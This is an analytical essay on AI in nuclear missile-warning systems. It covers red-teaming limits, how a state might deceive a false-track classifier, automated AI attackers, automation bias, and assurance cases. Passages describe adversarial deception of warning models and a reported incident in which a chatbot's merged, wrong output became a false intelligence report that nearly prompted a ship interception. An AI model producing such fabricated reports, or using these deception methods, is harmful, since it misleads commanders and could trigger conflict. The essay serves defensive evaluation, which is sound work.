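The office has also shrunk, and GAO found in 2026 that staff cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office developed gaps in expertise in fields such as electronic warfare, and 90 programmes left its oversight list. Some had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight.

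In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It listed limitations including networks that testers could not attack. In one case, the Space Force planned a simulated enemy attack on new command-and-control software for space operations. DOT&E found shortcomings in the draft plan and never received a revised one. The programme ran an assessment based on the unapproved plan, and did not intend to run a full adversarial test the following year.

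Some of the office's newer work resembles what a state would do. In six campaigns, red teams kept their access to military networks for long periods instead of starting again for each exercise. Nine other missions tested whether intruders could get into secure buildings and reach the computers inside. But commands that host exercises remained cautious about simulated attacks that might disrupt their training.

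### Military AI and nuclear systems

Much less is public about attacks on military AI. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E and its partners sped up work on methods for assessing machine learning. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the testers still lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI. In October 2024 the office joined an event at a Navy research centre that paired attacking and defending AI systems. Over the following year it hosted three working groups on assessment methods. Its latest annual report names AI assessments but does not give their results.

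Red-teaming methods are themselves in doubt for AI agents, which choose their own steps and can remember earlier work. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system in service is still the one the testers examined, but an agent that stores memories can change without any update. A filter that always gives the same score to the same measurements avoids several of these problems. The study also proposes that evidence should have defined expiry conditions, and this suits a filter too. A red team's result should expire when the developer retrains the filter or when a new satellite changes the data.

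The closest public record of a nuclear warning test covers a mobile ground station that processes SBIRS data and detects nuclear explosions. The Space Force finished the station's main operational test in December 2024 and accepted it in April 2025. DOT&E keeps its findings classified and publicly recommends only that the Space Force address all the recommendations in the classified report. In July 2025 testers examined the British early-warning radar at Fylingdales for vulnerabilities that an insider, or an outsider with physical access, could use. DOT&E also works with Strategic Command to assess nuclear command and communications. It publishes no detailed results for the radar or for nuclear command and communications.

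None of these public entries describes an attempt to deceive a satellite or radar by manipulating what it observes, and no public source describes a red-team attack on Northrop's filter. Either may have happened in secret. Secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help an enemy, but it prevents outsiders from judging how hard anyone has tried to make these attacks work.

### What a state has that a red team lacks

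A red team of four people working for two weeks puts in eight person-weeks. A state that assigned 50 people to the same problem for five years would put in about 13,000, roughly 1,600 times as many. The state also needs only one method that works, and can keep it hidden until it strikes.

The state knows how its own missiles fly, but the red team has to work from an estimate. A DOT&E group builds models of foreign weapons from intelligence and helps obtain foreign equipment for tests. But according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, rival powers are developing weapons faster than testers can produce validated models of them. The intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent electronic warfare programmes for ships. A red team may therefore miss a deception because its simulated missile cannot do what the real one can.

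Safety, security and cost also limit live tests. The US Missile Defense Agency did not use a hypersonic target in a flight mission until fiscal 2025. No range can reproduce a hundred missiles launched from another country's territory, so the warning system's owner has to simulate that attack, even though it is the most important case to test.

A state can also rehearse an attack on the filter during its regular missile tests, which American satellites watch. If a test flight included a change meant to fool the filter, and the filter marked the track as doubtful, operators might not investigate further. The warning centre would then have recorded a successful deception as a false alarm. The state might not learn that it had succeeded either, unless it had a source inside the centre.

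When a radar or other intelligence later confirms a launch, the owner's staff can look up how the filter labelled it and investigate every real launch that was labelled doubtful. With only five or six real events a month, this would take little time. It would not catch a launch that no other source confirmed.

### What the owner has

The owner can give its red team the filter itself, so the team can feed in any measurements, read the scores and try millions of combinations. A foreign state probably has to work on an imitation. The team can also change the measurements in ways no missile could. If this wider search finds no errors, that is better evidence that the filter is robust than if a team restricted to realistic flights had found none. More likely, it will find many errors, and engineers will have to work out which of them a missile could cause.

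The owner can also change the filter, so a state that has spent years preparing against one version may face another when it attacks, with no way to check whether its method still works. Retraining the filter helps only partly, because some errors remain afterward. Keeping the filter secret makes the state's preparation harder still, but it also limits outside scrutiny.

The owner therefore has its greatest advantage in finding errors inside the classifier, which depends mostly on access and computing power, while the state has its greatest advantage in physical deception because that depends mostly on knowledge of the missile. A red team with full access could justify some confidence about how the filter handles the measurements it receives, but much less about which measurements an enemy could make the satellite produce.

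### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If two red teams work separately, a system's owner can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws the system has.

Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B finds 15, of which 10 are among A's. Team B has found half of A's weaknesses. If B was just as likely to find the weaknesses that A missed, then B's 15 are about half of all the weaknesses, and the total is about 30:

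*N* ≈ (*n*A × *n*B) / *m* = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Here *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of weaknesses each team found, and *m* is the number they both found. Together the teams found 25 different weaknesses, which leaves about five unfound. Allowing for chance, the total could plausibly be from 25 to about 36, so between zero and about 11 could remain unfound.

The estimate is too low if some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. Suppose a filter has 60 weaknesses, and each of two teams has an 80% chance of finding any one of the 20 easy ones but a 5% chance of finding any one of the 40 hard ones. On average each team finds 18, with about 13 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 25. Since the teams have found 23 between them, the owner would conclude that two remain. In fact 37 remain, and nearly all of them are the hard weaknesses that a state with years to prepare would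 be looking for.

Weaknesses that neither team could ever find do not affect the calculation. If the filter had 500 more weaknesses that depended on an engine known only to the country that built it, the teams would still report 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate would still be 30.

The teams must also be independent. If they trained together or tried the same published attacks, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too low. If the owner tells one team to study flight paths and the other to study heat sources on the ground, they may find no weaknesses in common, and the formula would divide by zero. The estimate also requires that the developer not retrain the filter between the two attacks, because the teams would then be studying different filters.

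Weaknesses are also hard to count, because a single weakness in a classifier may be a whole family of similar flight paths. One team might report that family as one weakness and the other as six. In the first example, an analyst who defined "the same weakness" more strictly might accept only five of the ten matches, which would double the estimate to 60.

If two capable red teams with the same task find mostly different weaknesses, many more probably remain. If they find mostly the same ones, the owner learns much less, because the estimate of how many remain will be too low when some weaknesses are harder to find than others or the teams share habits. Comparing teams is therefore better for detecting a problem than for providing assurance. The number of remaining weaknesses is also different from the risk. If five remain, and a state has an independent 10% chance of finding each, it has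 a 41% chance of finding at least one.

### When AI systems do the attacking

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. It tests the view Tramèr and colleagues held in 2020 that nobody could automate attacks designed for a particular defence. One AI agent broke 75% of the defences written as student exercises, but only 13% of those from real research. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the research defences.

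Those results come from early 2025, so they are best read as a minimum for what an attacker could do now. Later that year, automated searches helped break 12 defences for language models. In 2026, an AI model helped find the attack on the HAWK signature scheme. Breaking a signature scheme differs from fooling a classifier, but both require finding a flaw that the designers missed.

Automation could relieve the shortage of red-team staff. A thousand agents working at human speed for 41 hours would do about as many hours of work as one person does in 20 years. A developer could attack every new version of a filter overnight and fix what the agents found before anyone used it. A rival state could buy the same labour, as could a smaller state or another group without its own specialists. The owner would still have the real filter to practise on, and the rival state the real missile. If both sides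 can search equally hard, the outcome depends more on these differences in information and on the quality of each side's simulator.

A benchmark also gives the owner a rough value for *q*, the chance that an attacker finds a weakness that exists. If an agent that breaks 21% of real defences fails to break a filter, the owner's 80% suspicion that it has a weakness should fall only to about 76%. Failure by an agent that breaks 90% of defences known to be weak would lower that suspicion much further, provided that success against image classifiers predicts success against track classifiers. The result would go out of date as attacking systems improve, so the owner should repeat the test with each stronger one. Two agents built on the same model would probably overlook the same weaknesses, so they would make poor teams for a capture-recapture estimate.

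Automated attackers need to be contained. Richard and colleagues point to failures involving cyber capabilities in AI evaluation programmes, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. A warning centre should let these attackers target only an isolated copy of the filter, on computers with no connection to the live warning network.

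## Whether keeping the model advisory contains the damage

Proofs, monitors and red teams all leave some chance that an enemy can mislead a warning model. A common reply is that people make every decision, so a deceived model can only give them bad advice, which they can reject. How well this limits the damage depends on what the model does before anyone looks at its output, and on what else those people can check.

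### Four jobs that people call advisory

A model can filter the tracks that operators see, rank them, give each one a confidence score, or recommend a response. People describe all four jobs as advisory, but each gives an attacker a different opportunity.

| Job | What the operator receives | How an attacker could hide a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Only the tracks the model lets through | Make the model remove the missile's track |
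| Ranking | Every track, in the model's order | Push the track so far down the list that nobody reaches it in time |
| Scoring | Every track, each with a number | Lower the number, so that the operator gives the track less attention |
| Recommending | A proposed response | Make the model propose waiting |

An operator cannot overrule a filter that hides tracks, because the hidden tracks never appear on the screen. The chance that an operator reports a missile is the chance that the filter shows its track multiplied by the chance that the operator recognises the track once it appears. Suppose operators recognise 99% of the missiles they see, but an attack makes the filter hide 99% of the enemy's missiles. Operators will then report about 1% of all the missiles, even though people made every decision and nearly all of those decisions were correct.

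Northrop's false-track filter, as Stengel describes it, comes closest to scoring, because it marks doubtful tracks without hiding them. Recommending a response is the most ambitious of the four jobs. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI could show a president which targets matter less or are already destroyed. He does not describe an existing system.

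### What must be true of the person

The case for relying on people has four premises:

1. The person has evidence that the deception did not affect.
2. There is time to examine that evidence.
3. The person is willing to overrule the model.
4. The person still has the skill to read the evidence without the model's help.

If each premise held in 90% of attacks, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66%. An enemy can also make several fail together. For example, a surprise attack leaves operators less time, and people short of time may rely more heavily on the machine.

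### Independent evidence

Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, imagine a Space Force sergeant on duty at Buckley, Colorado, in 2028. The sergeant used to check every alert against the sensor's settings and raw output. New machine learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible, so when the screen shows an incoming missile, the sergeant has nothing to compare it with. The scenario is fictional, but whether operators can see the raw data is a real design choice. Falcone and colleagues argue that the further operators are from the original data, the more they overestimate a system's accuracy. A reading of "attack" or "no attack" hides the ambiguities that someone interpreting a radar picture would see.

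With access to the raw data, an experienced person can catch the error when a flight path fools the classifier but would still look like a missile to them. This access does not protect against an enemy who has changed what the satellite observes, because the raw data contain the same deception. Early in an attack, there may be no second sensor to consult.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

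An incident in spring 2026 shows how an error can spread when people do not know that AI helped to produce what they are reading. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

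According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot merged public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up the result in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like conventional work.

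Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials discovered the mistake. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation, according to CNN's text as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

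This was an error, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that anyone set out to deceive the chatbot. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026).

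The chatbot was advisory by any definition. An analyst chose to ask it, an analyst sent the report, and officers planned the operation. People eventually caught the error, which supports the case for relying on them. But they could go back to the underlying intelligence, and a ship moves slowly enough to give them time to do so. A warning crew might have neither the underlying intelligence nor the time to check it.

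A year earlier, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, had warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI used outside the nuclear system could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in assessments that support nuclear planning. With such a label, readers of the ship report would have known to check it, but not what was wrong with it.

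### Time to use the evidence

In Falcone and colleagues' story, the sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and report it. People had about that long in two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew made the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and little independent evidence. Their main communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture that might have exposed the mistake, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

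*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid erred and established practice favoured the automatic settings. The US Defense Science Board's review of the Patriot's performance similarly found that crews had learned to trust the software. That training made sense for a system built to stop heavy missile attacks, which may leave no time for deliberation. Nuclear warning crews face the same time pressure.

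A government could give its crews more time by changing its nuclear policy. Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. A president who receives a warning could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would remain in force even if the president died or lost communications, so there would be less reason to launch at once, and operators could keep checking the warning after their first report.

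Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might send a convincing false warning through several systems, wait for the order, and then cut communications so that the president could not cancel it. They expect other means of communication to survive, since no warheads would have landed. The proposal would also do little about a hidden attack, because extra time to check warnings helps only if there is a warning.

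### Willingness to overrule the machine

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over other evidence. It causes errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An enemy who deceived a false-track filter would mainly cause errors of omission.

In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn reported one of the largest experiments on the subject. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. Some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after the participant answered, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an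 AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

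These figures count changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. The participants had got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. A trained warning operator would begin with much more skill.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

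Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled, but a success rate of one in 12 would be useful to an enemy.

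Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 516 trials for the cadets, about the number of all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If they counted all of those trials, many of the "rejections" came from participants who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answers.

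The cadets may have done better because of their training at West Point, but the comparison with the public cannot establish this. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets also faced no consequences for mistakes. Above all, the experiment could not test for errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving advice. It therefore provides little evidence about an operator who never examines a track because a filter has marked it doubtful.

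The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of well-calibrated trust, which it is for accidental errors. But tests on ordinary tracks do not cover deliberate deception, so a good test record could make operators more willing to accept the filter's label even when an enemy has fooled the filter.

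High accuracy can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. At 1,200 false alarms for each real event, an operator may see the model correctly label thousands of alarms as false before it gets one wrong. Falcone and colleagues make the same point about software that correctly reports "no attack" day after day.

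Defense One (2026) describes a more recent study, from January 2026, in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that users spent progressively less effort examining a language model's answers and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A chatbot that writes persuasive prose is very different from a filter that labels tracks, so the finding is more relevant to intelligence reports like the one about the Chinese ship.

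### When deferring is reasonable

An operator who accepts a wrong label is not necessarily biased. Suppose an operator's own evidence, independent of the filter, gives odds of 10 to 1 that a track is a missile. The filter labels the track false. In ordinary service it gives that label to 80% of false tracks and, to choose an invented figure, to one real missile in a thousand. The operator should multiply the odds by 0.001/0.8:

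10 × 0.001/0.8 = 0.0125

The odds that the track is a missile are 1 to 80, or a chance of about 1.2%, so the operator should accept the label.

Now suppose an enemy can make the filter label every one of its missiles false. The multiplier becomes 1/0.8, and the odds of a missile rise slightly, to 12.5 to 1, so the operator should report a missile with some confidence. The right decision therefore depends on whether the enemy has beaten the filter, and the operator can't tell, because the screen looks the same either way.

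An operator who thinks there is a 5% chance that the enemy has beaten the filter should put the chance that the track is a missile at about 39%, compared with 1.2% for an operator who relies on the tested error rate alone. A 39% chance is more than enough reason to keep investigating. Instructors should therefore give operators an estimate of the risk of deception along with the filter's test results, even though that estimate will be a judgement.

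Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. A warning centre that taught its operators to distrust every label would lose much of the filter's benefit, and might act on false alarms that the filter had correctly dismissed.

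### Keeping the skill

An operator who suspects deception still needs the skill to interpret the track. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to change their answers for each practice aircraft they got right. Among the cadets and their comparison group, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong AI advice. Skill may therefore do more to help people interpret the evidence than to help them resist the AI's advice.

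Using the model can also erode analysts' own skill. Defense One quotes a warning that AI may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to identify rare exceptions. Regular shifts without the model would preserve ordinary skill, but crews cannot practise on a real nuclear attack, the rarest event they could face, and instructors can simulate only the deceptions they have thought of.

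The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI for nuclear command with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such a test could measure the errors of omission that the aircraft experiments missed. A warning centre could insert simulated missiles into a normal shift, have the filter mark some of them doubtful, and count how many the crew reported and how quickly. The result would apply only to the deceptions tested, but it would be much better evidence than a statement that a human makes the final decision.

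### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Supporters of human control can point to three Cold War false alarms that people stopped. These cases are good evidence that a person can contain a machine's error, and in each one the person relied on something specific that they could check.

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered NORAD's live warning computers, and screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, whose own data showed no missiles, and within minutes they judged the warning false. The fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so the sensor data was still reliable.

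On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip at NORAD began randomly replacing zeros with 2s in messages. Displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed missiles approaching, and bomber crews started their engines. The numbers differed between command posts and kept changing in ways that made no sense. When officers checked with NORAD, its staff confirmed that no sensor had detected an attack. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

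On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had little to check the warning against, because ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles at that distance. He reported a false alarm, mainly because a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles and because he did not fully trust the new system. The radars later detected no missiles, which confirmed his judgement. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm.

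Even as evidence about accidents, three rescues are a small sample. If each false alarm had an independent 63% chance of ending in disaster, all three would still have ended safely 5% of the time. Other false alarms also ended safely, so the true chance is surely lower, but these three are too few to show how much lower.

A planned deception would also remove the clues that helped these officers. An enemy staging a false attack would try to show a plausible number of missiles, keep the data consistent between command posts, and deceive more than one sensor. It could also wait for a crisis, when an attack would seem more likely. Petrov's reasoning is now famous, so anyone planning such a deception knows that five missiles would be too few. Deceiving several sensors at once would be difficult, so dual phenomenology still offers real protection.

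All three cases were also false warnings, which gave officers a reason to start checking. If a state hid a real attack from a filter, a warning officer on an ordinary shift would see nothing unusual on the screen and have no reason to telephone the radar sites. The cases show that people can disbelieve a false alarm, but they offer little assurance that people would notice an attack that raised no alarm.

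AI could still help people prevent accidents like these. Agahi suggests using it to detect faulty equipment from unusual patterns in sensor readings. Such software might well have recognised the random 2s of 1980 sooner than the officers did. It would be less useful against an enemy who had designed the readings to look normal.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises about human control of nuclear weapons. Most cover the decision to use the weapons, and few cover the warning that leads to that decision.

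The United States made its broadest commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. As Vaddi recounts in ChinaTalk, it promised to keep a human in the loop, taking part in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" can reasonably include missile warning. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year.

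In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi calls this statement much simpler and narrower than the earlier American one, and hesitates to call it an agreement. Shanahan points out that it does not rule out using AI to produce the information that leaders see.

Shanahan also reports that an early draft of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asked governments to keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons, but it does ask states to train people to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues count nearly 60 countries that had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

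American law has a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, says that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. That wording covers what happens after a president decides, but a false warning would do its damage before that.

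In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Its subject is broad enough to include warning systems, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America (2026) reported that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Even as Bessent described it, the agreement requires that a person be involved, but not that the person have independent evidence or time to use it.

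These promises are narrow partly by design. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the issue at the White House, told ChinaTalk that AI will greatly benefit early warning and that keeping it out of nuclear command systems altogether would be a serious mistake. He wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. His position is coherent if AI makes warnings more accurate, but it assumes a president can make a sound decision with whatever information the warning system provides.

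Extending the promises to cover warning would not be enough if they required only a human in the loop. A filter that hid a missile from operators could satisfy even the 2022 wording, because a person would still assess every track on the screen. It would be more useful for governments to promise that no model will remove sensor data from operators' view, and that anyone who receives a warning will know whether a model helped produce it. Each government could adopt these rules alone, without waiting for a treaty or revealing how its software works.

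## What an assurance case for a warning model would have to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. For a warning model, it would combine the proofs, tests, safeguards and operating rules so that a reader could see which parts of the decision to use the model rest on evidence and which do not. No public source describes such a case for missile warning, but enough is known about Northrop's false-track filter to sketch one.

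### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts with a top claim, which the developer breaks into narrower claims until a test result, a proof or a record can support each one directly. Every step needs an argument that the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one. Suppose a developer claims that the filter never marks a known type of missile as doubtful, and offers a proof that it never does so in a simulator. The developer must then argue that the simulator represents the satellite closely enough for the proof to support the claim.

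A defeater is a reason that a step might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three kinds, which the simulator proof can illustrate. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a missile that the filter did mark as doubtful. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a bug in the verifier. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound, such as the simulator leaving out some kinds of weather.

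Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes for claims branch down to circles for evidence, with assumptions attached at the side. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines the symbols. Version 3 also covers challenges to an argument, so a diagram can show objections alongside support.

The notation does not tell a developer what evidence to collect. For machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and has a template for the matching part of the argument. In 2025 *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* extended the method to models that learn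 by trial and error. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, April 2026) describes the application closest to infrared satellites, in which AMLAS is used for models that interpret a ship's optical sensors and assurance becomes stricter as people play a smaller part.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter about the argument itself. Each step has a sideclaim that states the conditions under which the step is valid, because doubts about these conditions are often overlooked. In the example above, the sideclaim would be that the simulator matches the satellite. Reviewers must then resolve every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, which they may do only if its risk is negligible. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds a new way to quantify confidence,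 but only for arguments that have already passed these checks.

### A case for the false-track filter

The top claim could be that adding the filter does not make the warning centre more likely to dismiss a real attack, or leaders more likely to believe a false one. The claim also has to specify the adversary, which here is the state from the earlier threat model. That state controls how its own missiles fly and can stage misleading events, but it cannot edit the satellite's data.

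The claim compares the centre with and without the filter, so the owner must measure how well operators find missiles unaided, but does not need to establish an absolute failure rate.

The top claim holds only if six narrower claims all hold. In the table, "supportable" means that a careful owner could obtain good evidence for a claim, not that anyone has.

| Claim | Evidence an owner could obtain | Status |
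|---|---|---|
| **Threat model:** the list of deceptions omits none that the adversary could carry out | Intelligence on foreign missiles, sensor physics, red-team ideas | Open |
| **Integrity:** nobody has corrupted the training data or the software | Records of where each example came from, digital signatures, an independent rebuild of the software | Supportable, assuming no insider or undetected intruder also altered the records |
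| **Behaviour under attack:** no deception on the list makes the filter mark a missile as doubtful | Certificates around past launches, verified rules, attacks by a red team with full access | Supportable, assuming the simulator matches the satellite |
| **Monitoring:** no track leaves the operators' list, and the centre can revert to its older software | A proof of the small program that checks the list, daily running of the older software | Supportable |
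| **Human use:** operators find missiles and reject staged events as reliably as they would without the filter | Trials with simulated tracks during normal shifts | Supportable, assuming the simulated tracks resemble what an enemy would produce |
| **Updates:** no new version enters service until the owner has renewed the evidence for it | Version records, repeated tests, an official with authority to refuse | Supportable |

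The monitoring claim is the easiest to support because it concerns simple software rather than missile recognition. According to Sodders, the filter would be added to the existing system without disturbing its processing algorithms, so the older software should remain available as a fallback.

The simulator is the weak point in the case for the model's behaviour under attack. The owner could check it by staging some of the listed deceptions in front of real sensors. Sodders describes Project Paladin, a spacecraft with payloads meant to recreate various scenarios and stimulate sensors on the ground and in orbit. It was a runner-up in the competition that funded the filter. Its purpose was to improve readiness, but similar equipment could test whether a real satellite records what the simulator predicts.

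Supporting the claim about human use would require a long trial. Suppose operators report 98% of simulated missiles without the filter, and the owner wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 97% with it. The usual statistical test would require about 3,800 simulated missiles with the filter and 3,800 without it. At ten a day, the trial would last about two years. The claim may also be false, because operators are meant to spend less time on the tracks that the filter marks.

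### Why the threat model stays open

The defeater for the threat model is that the adversary has a way of deceiving the satellite that is not on the list. To resolve it, the owner would need evidence that no such method exists. Tests and proofs cover only deceptions that somebody has specified, and a red team's failure to think of more is weak evidence about what a state could devise. Intelligence might reveal a foreign programme, but the absence of reports would not show that there is none.

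The owner also cannot accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby require the chance that a doubt was wrongly set aside, combined with the worst possible consequence, to fall below a threshold. Here the worst consequence is that a real nuclear attack is dismissed, and nobody can show that the chance is small enough to offset it.

The owner could narrow the top claim to cover only the deceptions on the list. Richard and colleagues similarly find that, for AI agents in military command, the documented methods can support narrow claims but not broad ones about a whole system. A narrowed case for the filter could be complete and honest. But the adversary could still use deceptions that aren't on the list, so whoever approves the filter would have to accept that risk openly, without evidence of its size.

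A more promising approach is to limit how much depends on the filter's label. Suppose the trials show that operators report 98% of simulated missiles when the filter leaves them unmarked and 93% when it marks them as doubtful. Even an enemy who controlled every label could then lower the reporting rate by only about five percentage points. This limit holds for any method of deceiving the filter, including methods nobody has listed.

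But the limit applies only to tracks like those in the trials. An enemy would prefer a track that also looks ambiguous to people, and a label probably sways people most when they are unsure. Operators might report 60% of such tracks when unmarked and 20% when marked, a drop of 40 percentage points in the enemy's favor. To rule out such a drop, the owner would have to know which ambiguous tracks the enemy can produce, which is the same claim that was left open earlier.

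### Combining the doubts

Set the open claim aside and suppose that the owner is 95% confident in each of the other five. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The five claims may not be independent. In the worst case, no two of them would fail together, so the five 5% doubts add up to 25% and leave 75% confidence that all the claims hold. If a single hidden problem, such as a spy in the development team, would make all five fail together, confidence could be as high as 95%. It cannot be higher, because all five claims together cannot be more likely to hold than the least likely one. If the owner adds the open claim at a 50% chance, overall confidence falls to about 39% if all six claims are independent, and cannot exceed 50% even if they are not.

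A confidence of 77% is not a failure rate, so it cannot be compared directly with the limits of one in a million or one in a billion that engineers apply to nuclear weapon accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects the two:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is, and *R*₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the filter adds nothing to the chance of dismissing an attack if the argument is correct, and adds 0.1 if it is wrong. With *P* at 0.77, the added risk is 0.23 × 0.1, or 2.3% per attack. To bring that down to one in a million, the owner would need to be 99.999% sure of the whole argument. No one could honestly claim to be that sure that there are no undiscovered intruders or that a simulator is realistic.

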